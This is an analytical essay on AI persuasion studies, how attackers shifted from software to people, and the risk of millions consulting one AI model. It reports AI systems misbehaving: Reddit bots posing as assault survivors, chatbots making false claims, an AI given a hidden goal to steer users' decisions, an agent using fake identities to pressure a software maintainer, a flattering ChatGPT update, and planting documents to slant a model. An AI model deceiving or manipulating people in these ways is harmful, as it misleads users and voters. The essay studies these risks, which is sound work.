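Voters usually know more about a presidential candidate than about an obscure policy, so their views of the candidate may be harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Discussing policy was more effective than discussing the candidate's personality.

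Much of the movement came from people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the overall American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits. The contrast suggests that AI has more influence where people have not settled their views, although the questions also differed in other ways.

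The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A campaign that used such a model could therefore mislead voters without intending to.

About a third of the effect in the election research remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai, and the 2025 research on policy issues found a similar 36 to 42%. The effects shrink further over longer periods. Participants in the contest with expert humans were surveyed again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable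 effect on how much they gave.

Persuasion that fades can still serve an attacker who needs only a vote next Tuesday or a bank transfer this afternoon. Changing what a country believes would be harder, because the attacker would have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### What these experiments leave open

None of these experiments shows the control over arbitrary beliefs that Steinhardt fears. Many people already held the policy positions, and the debaters had picked theirs because they expected to argue them well. Even so, about half of those who began as opponents did not switch sides after talking with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that other researchers have used AI to persuade people of conspiracy theories, so AI can spread unreasonable beliefs too. But moving some people toward a false belief falls far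 short of choosing what a particular person will think.

Researchers also paid the participants to talk to the AI, and in the election research the participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Outside a study, people can leave the conversation, and they hear from other persuaders who disagree with the AI. The petition and policy studies both identify getting people to engage as a likely bottleneck for real campaigns.

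The experiments may also understate the danger. They tested one or a few conversations between strangers, whereas a person may talk with the same AI assistant every day for years and come to trust it. The persuaders also did not threaten anyone or impersonate a participant's boss. And an average is the wrong measure for fraud, which can succeed even if most targets don't believe it. The scammers who targeted Arup needed to convince only one employee.

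### The limits of testing on people

Harsher and more realistic experiments could fill some of these gaps, but they would involve treating people in ways that researchers have good reason to avoid. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual elements of informed consent. Participants should receive a full account of the research, understand it, agree voluntarily and be free to withdraw at any time. Giving a full account undermines a study of manipulation, because people who know exactly how someone will try to mislead them are no longer ordinary targets.

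Some research ethicists accept deception if researchers explain it afterwards in a debriefing. This works well enough when the deception is about something trivial. But if an experiment has given someone a false belief about a vaccine, the debriefing is only another attempt at persuasion, and it may fail. The problem is worse when the harm is more severe, and no responsible researcher would test how many weeks of conversation it takes to make a healthy person delusional.

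Researchers can sometimes measure long-term effects by removing an influence instead of adding one. Economists have paid a random selection of Facebook users to stop using the site and then compared their well-being with that of other users. A similar study of AI would need participants willing to give it up, and it could only measure influences that people are already exposed to.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly placed AI bots on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported in April 2025 that the bots made more than a thousand comments. Some bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the AI in its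 instructions that the forum's users had given informed consent.

In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a spokesperson said the university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not binding. The researchers apologized to the moderators for breaking the forum's rules. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the topic's importance had made the study necessary. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, had no doubt that the experiment was unethical. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but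 warned the principal investigator.

Unlike the paid studies, the Zurich experiment tested people in their normal surroundings who did not know they were being tested. A draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by how often users marked their view as changed. But the researchers then decided not to publish, so nobody outside the project can properly check the figure. It would be difficult to interpret even if they could, because users of that forum have asked others to change their minds, and a bot that claims to have survived an assault is persuasive partly because of its invented life story.

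Persuasion experiments can produce dangerous data even when participants consent. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the contest with expert humans, does not let researchers share more than a small set of example transcripts. The transcripts often contain personal data, and combined with a record of how much each conversation changed someone's views, they could be used to train a more persuasive AI.

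### Simulated people

In a 2026 essay, Steinhardt proposed replacing some of these human participants with simulations. An AI system would play a user, perhaps a lonely or anxious one, and evaluators would record how the model under test behaved toward it. They could run thousands of such conversations without harming anyone, and give every model the same users. These simulated users would be close to the copies that software testers rely on. He also wanted large studies of real people to check the simulations and measure long-term effects.

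A reader objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also help someone use AI to manipulate them. A manipulator could try millions of messages on the simulated users and keep the ones that worked.

Steinhardt agreed that this was a real concern, but replied that less powerful simulations could be enough. He argued that evaluators can study how a model behaves toward people by using simulated users just realistic enough for the model to treat them as it would treat a person. They can learn how that behavior affects people in the long run from real people. An unscrupulous company might use the simulations to find messages that produce a quick response, but it could already do that by experimenting on its own customers. Independent evaluators have no customers to study, so he expects simulations to help them more than they help large companies.

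The reply is convincing for large companies but weaker for a criminal group or a small propaganda outfit. Like an evaluator, these groups lack millions of users and would gain just as much from simulated ones. The 2025 experiments show that the risk is practical. Their tool for choosing responses crudely simulated one human reaction, a change of opinion, and made a small model about 50% more persuasive.

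Steinhardt's distinction still helps, because a simulated user can talk like a person without being able to predict what would change a person's mind. An evaluator could use one to count how often a model flatters, lies or presses the user to keep talking. This design is safer, but it shows only whether a model tries to manipulate people, not how well it succeeds. Measuring success still requires human participants or a simulation so accurate that someone might want to steal it.

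### Developers' thresholds for manipulation

AI companies have to decide when a model is persuasive enough to need special safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy for rating dangerous abilities, included persuasion. At the medium level, a model could write content about as persuasive as typical human writing. At the critical level, it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

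On that scale, the models that beat champion debaters would be above medium, but a model that leaves half of its opponents unconvinced is far below critical. OpenAI stopped using the scale in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the framework and limited the framework to abilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

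Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation to its equivalent policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways that would reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

This definition is closer to what defenders care about than a score for persuasive writing, since it includes behavior and excludes harmless influence. It is also much harder to test, because experimenters can ethically offer participants a petition or a one-pound donation, but not the chance to lose their savings or refuse a medicine they need. Evaluators must therefore extrapolate from small decisions to serious ones when deciding whether a model has reached the level. The petition experiments give reason for caution, because even signatures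 could not be predicted from opinions.

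## Predicting where attackers go: from software to people

The persuasion experiments measure how well an AI can persuade someone who is already talking to it. Defenders also have to guess whom attackers will approach, and how. A common prediction in computer security is that attackers turn to people when technical defenses improve, because they look for the easiest way to get what they want.

Suppose that breaking into a company through a software flaw costs a criminal $2,000 per success, counting failed attempts, and that deceiving an employee costs $5,000. The criminal uses the flaw. If faster patching raises the cost of the software route to $8,000, the criminal switches to deception. The company has added $6,000 to the cost of one route, but the criminal pays only $3,000 more than before.

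The prediction assumes that attackers can get the same thing by targeting software or people, that they know roughly how hard each is, and that technical defenses improve. It becomes true by definition if people call whatever attackers do the easiest option. A fair way to test it is to pick a particular defense and look at what attackers did after it was introduced.

### From macros to pasted commands

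For years, criminals emailed Office documents containing macros, small programs that run inside a document. Office displayed a warning, and the criminals had to persuade the recipient to click a button that let the macro run. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet and would no longer offer that button. Microsoft began rolling out the change in April, paused it, and resumed in late July.

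Attackers adapted before Microsoft had finished introducing its block on macros. The security company Proofpoint reported in July 2022 that the use of macros in the malicious email campaigns it tracked had fallen by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Attackers had first turned to another technical method, using other kinds of file, such as disk images and shortcuts, that could carry a harmful program past the block.

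Proofpoint first saw the technique called ClickFix almost two years later, in March 2024, and described it that June. A web page shows a fake error message, or a fake test that the visitor is human, and tells the visitor to paste and run a harmful command that the page has already copied to the clipboard. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, describes dozens of groups using ClickFix in 2025, with lures that included meeting invitations and driver updates.

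ClickFix is weaker evidence for the prediction than it seems, because the macro attack also depended on deceiving someone. Microsoft's change removed a deception that needed one click, and attackers eventually adopted one that has the victim do by hand, in several deliberate steps, what the macro did automatically. Because of the delay, other causes may have contributed to the shift. ClickFix spread widely, but Mandiant lists it among the miscellaneous ways attackers get into systems, which together accounted for 13% of its 2025 investigations.

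### From one-time codes to the help desk

Criminals used to need only a stolen password to log in to someone's account from anywhere. In February 2011 Google began offering all its users one-time codes to type in after the password, and many other companies did the same. Some later replaced the code with a prompt on the user's phone, so the user only had to tap "approve".

Attackers found that they could wear people down with these prompts. In March 2022 Microsoft described how Lapsus$, an extortion group, used stolen passwords to trigger prompts, hoping the user would eventually approve one. In September 2022 an intruder did this to an Uber contractor, who approved one after repeated requests.

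In May 2023 Microsoft began requiring everyone who approved logins with its app to type in a number shown on the login screen, which had been optional. Someone who isn't logging in has no number to type, so they can no longer carelessly approve an attacker's login. But an attacker can still phone the help desk. Mandiant describes how a group it calls UNC3944 posed as employees and asked help-desk staff to reset passwords and change second-step login settings. Even a hardware security key offers little protection if the help desk agrees to register the attacker's device instead.

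In the first half of 2025, another group, UNC6040, phoned employees and talked them into authorizing the group's own version of a legitimate business application, which gave the attackers access to the employers' data.

These events overlapped more than the prediction suggests. Microsoft reported in March 2022 that Lapsus$ was phoning help desks, more than a year before the company made number matching compulsory. Attackers had several methods at once and relied more on the ones defenders had not blocked. This is encouraging for anyone trying to predict the next attack, because some group may already be using it.

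### What the breach records show

Anyone can pick two sequences that fit a prediction, so records of many breaches test it better. Mandiant reports on the intrusions it investigates. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) combines more than 22,000 breaches from many contributors. The table shows the share of cases that began with each method of entry, counting only those where investigators could identify the method.

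| First step | Mandiant 2022 | Mandiant 2023 | Mandiant 2024 | Mandiant 2025 | Verizon, year to Oct. 2024 | Verizon, year to Oct. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 38% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 31% |
| Stolen credentials | 14% | 10% | 16% | 9% | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 22% | 17% | 14% | 6% | 16% | 16% |
| Live deception (Mandiant: by voice) | not separate | not separate | not separate | 11% | not separate | 6% |

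Neither set of records shows a general move from software to people. By 2025, exploiting software flaws was the most common first step in both, for the sixth year running in Mandiant's records and for the first time in Verizon's. Mandiant's figures for email and voice phishing add up to 17% in 2025, the same as its phishing figure for 2023 and lower than its figure for 2022.

In Mandiant's data, attackers did change how they deceive people. Email phishing fell by almost three-quarters in three years, while voice phishing became the second most common way in. Mandiant notes that automated defenses have much more trouble with a live person who steers the conversation than with a mass email. Verizon found that 41% of the social engineering breaches it studied, meaning those that began by deceiving someone, involved channels other than email alone. In practice exercises, about 2% of people fell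 for lures sent by phone or text, compared with 1.4% for email, although the phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

Part of the change in the table comes from how Verizon defines its categories. In 2026, Verizon began counting pretexting (deception in which the attacker responds to the victim) as a separate first step. Many pretexting cases also involve stolen credentials, and under the old method the share for credentials would have been 16% instead of 13%. Verizon also describes pretexting inconsistently, saying in one passage that its overall share was roughly unchanged from the year before and in another that its use as a first step increased substantially.

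Which stage of a breach investigators count matters even more. Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) reported that nearly 38% of breaches in that year's edition used compromised credentials. The 2026 figure is 39% when Verizon counts stolen credentials at any point in a breach, so comparing the 2024 figure with the 13% of 2026 would wrongly suggest that password theft had collapsed.

Other categories can also include attacks that began with deception. Mandiant usually records "stolen credentials" when the first sign of trouble is a login with a valid password, but the attacker may have obtained that password by tricking someone months earlier. Sophos (2026), another security company, gets a different ranking because it groups phishing, password guessing and other misuse of accounts as attacks on identity, which it finds dominant. That grouping is useful to someone who protects accounts,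 but it is little help in measuring deception because it includes attacks that don't involve any, such as password guessing.

A few popular products can also distort the shares. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that exploitation as a way in had almost tripled in a year, and linked the rise to flaws in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and similar products. One such flaw can lead to many breaches at once, even if few attackers have changed their preferred route. For the 2026 edition, Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which may have raised exploitation's share further.

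### Why software was still the easier route

The rise in exploitation is consistent with the idea that attackers take the easiest route, because technical defenses got worse in the same period. Verizon looked at software flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. In 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organization had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11.

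Attackers therefore had less reason to leave software. Verizon examined 991 of the listed flaws that attackers had used in the previous twelve months and found that nearly half were in use almost every day. About 80% of the flaws in almost daily use dated from before 2024, so owners had had plenty of time to install patches.

A better test of the prediction compares targets that differ in how well their software is maintained. Companies that use cloud services leave much of the patching to the provider. SecurityWeek reports that in Mandiant's cloud cases, voice phishing was the most common first step at 23%, followed by email phishing at 15%, while exploits accounted for only 6%. Across all of Mandiant's cases, exploits were the most common first step, at 32%.

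This is the strongest support for the prediction in any of these records. It isn't conclusive, because two prolific criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, drove much of the voice phishing. Cloud services also differ from older systems in other ways. For example, employees can log in to them from anywhere, so a stolen password is worth more.

Attackers can also respond to better technical defenses by switching to other technical methods, as they did after Microsoft blocked macros. In Verizon's cases of complex intrusion, the use of legitimate remote-management software to control victims' machines grew by 240% in a year, while that of purpose-built backdoors fell by 27%. Companies often allow the legitimate tools, so intruders who use them look like ordinary administrators.

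Breach records leave out many attacks on people. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reaches someone who shouldn't have it, so its figures could omit a fraud like the one at Arup, which took money but may not have exposed data. The FBI's Internet Crime Report covers such cases because it counts complaints from victims. It recorded 300,497 complaints of phishing and related impersonation in 2022, 298,878 in 2023 and 193,407 in 2024. Complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to redirect payments, stayed between 21,000 and 22,000 a year.

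The FBI's complaint numbers don't show a surge in deception either, but they depend on who files a complaint. They also can't show a shift away from software, because the FBI has no category for break-ins through software flaws. Victims generally learn that someone tricked them, but few can tell how an intruder got into a computer.

### Whether AI is moving attacks back toward software

If AI makes flaws much easier to find, then by the same reasoning attackers should return to software. The 2026 reports cannot be used to test this, because Mandiant's data end in December 2025 and Verizon's in October 2025, before models such as Claude Mythos found thousands of flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) makes the same point about timing and attributes the rise in exploitation to slow patching.

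Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups it had acted against for malicious use of its AI models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the methods of first entry they sought help with, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting software flaws. Most of their requests concerned well-known techniques, and less than 2.5% of the techniques were rare. The data cover only users Anthropic caught, and more skilled attackers may have avoided notice or used other models.

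AI's help with phishing has not visibly affected breaches. Verizon had earlier found that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled, yet the share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced criminals write better English without making their messages more successful, though it cannot measure fraud against individuals.

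This may differ from the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters because a phishing email is usually one short message, not a long conversation. On a phone call, AI would have to speak at about human speed, and a similar limit removed its lead over the coached debaters. AI might therefore contribute to voice fraud mainly through the number of calls it can make, rather than its skill on each one.

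AI can help attackers exploit software even if they never look for new flaws. In September 2025, according to Schneier on Security, a research team showed that it could quickly reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. Since a typical organization takes weeks to patch, attackers who did the same would have working exploits while many targets are still exposed. A company like Mozilla, which can find and fix its own flaws with AI, may become harder to attack while slower organizations become easier to attack. Attackers could then target people at companies like Mozilla and software at slower organizations, and an average across all breaches would hide both changes.

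### Manipulating a person to get into software

Attackers can also combine the two routes. XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years, an unpaid programmer named Lasse Collin maintained it mostly alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow, and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. He answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that he had limited capacity for it. He gradually shared control with Jia Tan, who was approving changes by early 2023. Most researchers believe the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan, although nobody has publicly established who ran it.

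In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor, which could have let its owner run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, most of the Linux versions that included the backdoor were test versions.

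The attack took more than two years, which is hard to explain as a search for the quickest route. It makes more sense given that gaining one maintainer's trust could have provided access to a very large number of servers. Much of the manipulation consisted of things that a healthy project welcomes, such as competent help and users who want updates, so a filter checking each message for lies would have found little to block.

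If the backdoor had spread, a breach report would probably have listed the victims under compromised software, because nobody at their own organizations had been deceived. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused.

### What a defender of beliefs can infer

A thief blocked by better patching can go after the same money through an employee. But someone who wants to change how people vote has to reach the voters however secure their software is, so better patching gives little reason to expect more political manipulation. One partial exception is propagandists who steal documents to leak them, who may forge documents instead if better security stops the theft.

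Attackers' movement from one channel to another is more likely to carry over. Intruders kept deceiving people but shifted from email toward the phone. A platform that gets better at removing misleading public posts should likewise expect some manipulators to move to private messages, small groups or conversations with AI systems. Manipulators may also target people who, like help-desk staff and software maintainers, can make exceptions for others. Moderators and news editors are in a similar position, and their employers could consider in advance what a patient, friendly impostor might persuade them to do.

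How quickly this would happen is much harder to predict, because criminals and propagandists get different feedback. An extortionist knows whether a victim has paid (by Verizon's count, 69% of ransomware victims in 2025 did not), so criminals can drop a method that stops making money. The people running a political campaign seldom learn whether it changed anyone's vote, so they may keep using a method that fails or overlook one that works. A government-funded campaign also doesn't have to make a profit.

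The two kinds of attacker also need to succeed with different numbers of people. A criminal may need only one victim, but changing a national election usually takes thousands of voters. A method that works on one person in a hundred can make a criminal rich and still be too weak to change an election result.

Breach records were not designed to track political influence. Verizon identified a financial motive in 86% of the social engineering breaches in its data and espionage in 25%, with some cases counted under both. Breach records omit campaigns that spread false stories without breaking into anything. To predict where such campaigns will go, defenders would need separate records of which channels manipulators used before and after a platform changed its rules.

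## Estimating how many people the same attack works on

Whether one trick can sway enough voters to change an election depends on how similar their vulnerabilities are. In computer security, the worst case is a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming for a population of near-identical systems in which one exploit works on all of them. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) cites the best-known agricultural example, the Irish potato famine of 1845 to 1849, when a rot destroyed a crop of genetically identical plants.

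### A worm that needed ten minutes

On 25 January 2003 a worm, a program that copies itself between machines without anyone's help, began spreading among computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database software. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet of data, which each infected machine sent to random internet addresses, about 4,000 a second at first, without waiting for replies. Any vulnerable machine that received the packet started doing the same.

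At least 75,000 machines had the flaw, out of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so roughly one packet in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine. An infected machine sending 4,000 packets a second would infect another about every 14 seconds, so the number of infections would double about every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) gives the actual doubling time as 8.5 seconds.

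The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, even though Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. Airlines canceled flights and cash machines stopped working. Many administrators began blocking the worm's packets within an hour, but by then it had reached almost every machine it could infect.

According to the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), common software suffers more from worms because attackers prefer to target it and because a worm aimed at it finds victims more often. Slammer shows that a worm can succeed against less common software if it spreads fast enough. The Code Red worm infected 359,000 machines in 2001, but Slammer spread roughly a hundred times faster through a smaller population. Moore and colleagues concluded that attackers could now reach 20,000 scattered machines, which they would once have ignored, in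 under an hour. Similarly, if AI makes persuasive messages almost free to produce, it may become worthwhile to write one for a small language community or the members of a single church.

### Making machines different on purpose

Six years before Slammer, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that copies of a program are alike in more ways than they need to be. The copies must give the same results, but they don't have to arrange data in memory the same way. An attacker who overflows a block of memory often wants to overwrite the address at which the program will continue. To hit that address, the attacker has to know how far it lies from the start of the block.

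Forrest and colleagues altered a compiler, which turns written code into a program a machine can run, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes of empty space to each larger block. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed, and the programs they timed ran about as fast as before. Only eight amounts of space were possible, so an attack was less likely to work on the next machine but still could. In March 2006 Microsoft announced a related kind of randomization for Windows Vista, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

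This defense works because a programming language defines what a program must do, and defenders can randomly vary whatever the definition leaves open. Nobody has a similar definition for human judgment. People do differ, but nobody chose their differences to disrupt attacks. *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2007) gives another reason to be careful with the comparison. Somayaji, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, judged that biological metaphors had described malicious software better than they had helped anyone build defenses.

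In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the case against monoculture a political one. By one estimate, more than 97% of personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. They argued that spare computers don't help if the same attack can reach all of them, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry or in government. The trade group that published the report had already argued against Microsoft's dominance during antitrust proceedings, although it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer lost his job at the consultancy @Stake after the report came out.

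A 50% limit would protect half of the machines, but it wouldn't give defenders much time. A worm like Slammer would have half as many targets, so the number of infected machines would take twice as long to double. If nothing else slowed the worm, it would reach 90% of its targets in about five minutes instead of three.

### Why uniform machines can be safer

The main objection to diversity is that it takes money and attention. In *Diversity has a cost*, a reply to Geer, Dave Aucsmith compared computers with aircraft. An airline standardizes its fleet to save on purchases and maintenance, rather than flying as many types of plane as possible in case one has a design defect.

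Schneier signed the 2003 report, but by 2010 he had accepted much of this objection. One operating system secured by experts can be safer than two run by people who know each less well. Two systems also provide far less variety than the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America. And computers with the same operating system differ more than they seem to. The Storm worm affected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had different settings, firewalls or antivirus programs.

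The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008) reports an expert workshop's conclusions about the plan in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. Uniformity helps against attacks that exploit badly chosen settings, since experts can work out one good configuration and install it everywhere, but it hurts when the flaw is in the software itself. The experts therefore recommended going ahead, but with the kind of artificial diversity that Forrest and colleagues had tested. They had no data on how common each type of attack was, so they based their advice on the belief that bad settings were the bigger problem.

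Minds have the same uniformity, but no team of experts can correct one mind and install the correction in all the others. Software can be fixed this way, though owners don't always install the patch. Every computer that the Slammer worm infected could have been patched beforehand.

### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose an attack reaches a million people, and each has a 1% chance of falling for it. If their outcomes are independent, knowing that one person fell for it doesn't change the odds for anyone else. About 10,000 people will fall for it, and the number will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300.

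Now suppose that all million people have the same weaknesses, and the attack has a 1% chance of exploiting one of those weaknesses. It then has a 1% chance of working on everyone and a 99% chance of working on no one, so the average is still 10,000 people. The table adds a case in between, with 100 groups of 10,000 people. In this case, the attack works on either everyone in a group or no one in it, and each group's outcome is independent of the others.

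| Who falls together | Average number who fall | Chance that nobody falls | Chance that at least half fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all independent) | 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Each group of 10,000 | 10,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

Even coarse diversity, then, almost removes the risk of a total loss.

The averages are equal only if the attacker can't test attacks in advance. If everyone is alike, the attacker can try an attack on one person to learn whether it will work on everyone else. With 300 unrelated attacks, each with a 1% chance of working, the attacker has about a 95% chance of having at least one that works on everybody. If an attack's success on one person is independent of its success on others, testing won't turn up an attack that works on everybody, because each of the 300 would still work on only about 10,000 people.

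Whether an attack changes the result of an election depends on the margin. Suppose one candidate leads by 520,000 votes to 480,000, and everyone who falls for the attack votes for the other candidate. If voters fall for it independently, about 5,200 of the leader's voters switch, which cuts the lead from 40,000 to about 29,600. The attack would reverse the result only if the lead were under roughly 10,000 votes. An attack on a shared weakness usually changes nothing, but when it works it can overturn any lead. Diversity therefore protects most elections but does little for a very close one.

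The harm also depends on who is left to correct the mistake. In the independent case, the chance that someone's ten closest friends all fall for the same attack is one in a hundred billion billion, so almost everybody knows somebody who can warn them. If everyone falls for it, nobody is left to notice, including the editors, judges and election officials who would normally step in. Real friends give less protection than the independent case suggests, because they tend to share a language, beliefs and sources of news, so an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the rest.

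### How alike people are as targets

None of the persuasion experiments directly measures how strongly people's failures are linked, but people probably resemble the Storm worm's targets. People share a basic mental architecture, including limits on attention and memory, much as those computers shared an operating system. Their languages, beliefs and social ties differ, though, and each of these differences hinders an attacker at a different point.

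Language affects whether a message makes sense to the reader. A forged letter from the Polish tax office is useless in Peru, but posing as an authority works in both countries once someone has rewritten the letter, which AI makes easy. Beliefs affect whether the message appeals to the reader. The same claim about a candidate can please one voter and annoy another, and translating it doesn't change that. Social ties matter mostly after the reader has seen the message, when a relative or colleague may notice that something is wrong.

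Differing beliefs may protect people less than expected. In his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argued that when people from opposing political groups receive the same persuasive information, their views usually shift in the same direction and by similar amounts. They still disagree afterward because their views were different to begin with. The American election experiment with chatbots fits this only loosely. Much of the shift came from people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, though committed supporters had less room to increase their support.

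Groups can shift in parallel without everyone in them being persuaded. Coppock compared averages, which can match even if individuals within each group respond very differently, and most of the shifts were small. But his finding makes an attacker's tests more useful, because a message that works on one audience will probably work about as well on another. The same is true when defenders test a correction.

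If people differed greatly in which arguments move them, tailoring a message to the individual should make it more persuasive. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment, GPT-4 argued about politics more persuasively when given its listeners' age, education and similar details. In another, its single messages were no more persuasive with such data. The large British experiments on political issues also found very little benefit from tailoring.

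Wachowiak and colleagues also ran their own test of tailoring, in an experiment mainly about an AI assistant that warns users of manipulation. Each of 120 participants made four decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, after talking with an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, and in one of those two it also received the participant's scores on a personality questionnaire and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing.

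The profile made no significant difference in any of the four scenarios. The estimates ranged from 18.8 percentage points fewer successes in the hiring decision to 20.1 more in a business pitch. Each estimate compares two groups of only about 30 people each, so chance alone could produce differences that large. The experiment could also have missed a real benefit, as its authors acknowledge.

Profiles didn't help in thousands of simulated conversations either, although the AI's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the personality the researchers gave the simulated target. If real people are similar, they differ more in how easily they give in than in what works on them. An attacker would then gain more from choosing whom to approach than from rewriting the message for each person. Another explanation is that current models can't make good use of what they know about a person.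 A year of daily conversation could also give an assistant much more information than five personality scores.

An attacker may not need a profile of its target if it can adapt as it goes. For *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained one neural network to imitate how people choose in simple games, trained a second network to steer the first, and then tested the second on real people. In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes gave a reward. The network controlled when each option gave one, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. Participants still picked the option it was steering them toward about 70% of the time.

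One trained system influenced many strangers by reacting to each person's choices. The games were artificial, with little at stake, and a habit of clicking on one option is not a belief. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to influence political opinions, building a tool that chose the most persuasive reply in a conversation. The method came nowhere near working on everyone.

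### When millions of people consult the same AI

People who differ in every other way can still share an adviser. Suppose a million people who would have judged a forged message independently all ask the same AI model whether it is genuine. Those who follow its answer will either all be fooled or all be correct, as in the last row of the table.

Copies of a model are also more alike than people are. When Wachowiak and colleagues had AI models simulate their human participants, any single model predicted human decisions badly because its decisions varied too little from one run to the next.

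A fault in a widely used model can start with its maker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The next month Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed both faults quickly because they were obvious. An owner who wanted to favor a candidate could make a much smaller change, such as changing which facts the model mentions first. That would be harder to notice, since each user would see only their own conversation. Outsiders could try to get a similar result by planting false documents where the model will find them.

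This second monoculture can be fixed in a way that minds can't, because a company can correct its model once for all users. Researchers can also test the model for a slant by asking it a thousand questions, which would be much harder to do with a million separate human advisers. But the correction doesn't change beliefs that users have already formed, and if the bias is the owner's own, the owner will want to keep it.

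A limit like the one Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems would keep any one model from advising more than half of the population, but half of the voters is still far more than the margin of victory in most elections. Asking several models helps more, provided that their errors are unrelated. If two assistants each have a 1% chance of accepting a forgery, both accept it once in 10,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in 100 when they have the same flaw. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so shared flaws are likely.

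The random variation that AI models already have gives little protection. Forrest and colleagues' random spacing stopped an attack that depended on exact positions in memory, but a false claim can still mislead when it is reworded. A knowledgeable friend is more likely than a second chatbot to catch a chatbot's mistake, unless the friend has asked the same chatbot.

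## Training people to resist phishing and manipulation

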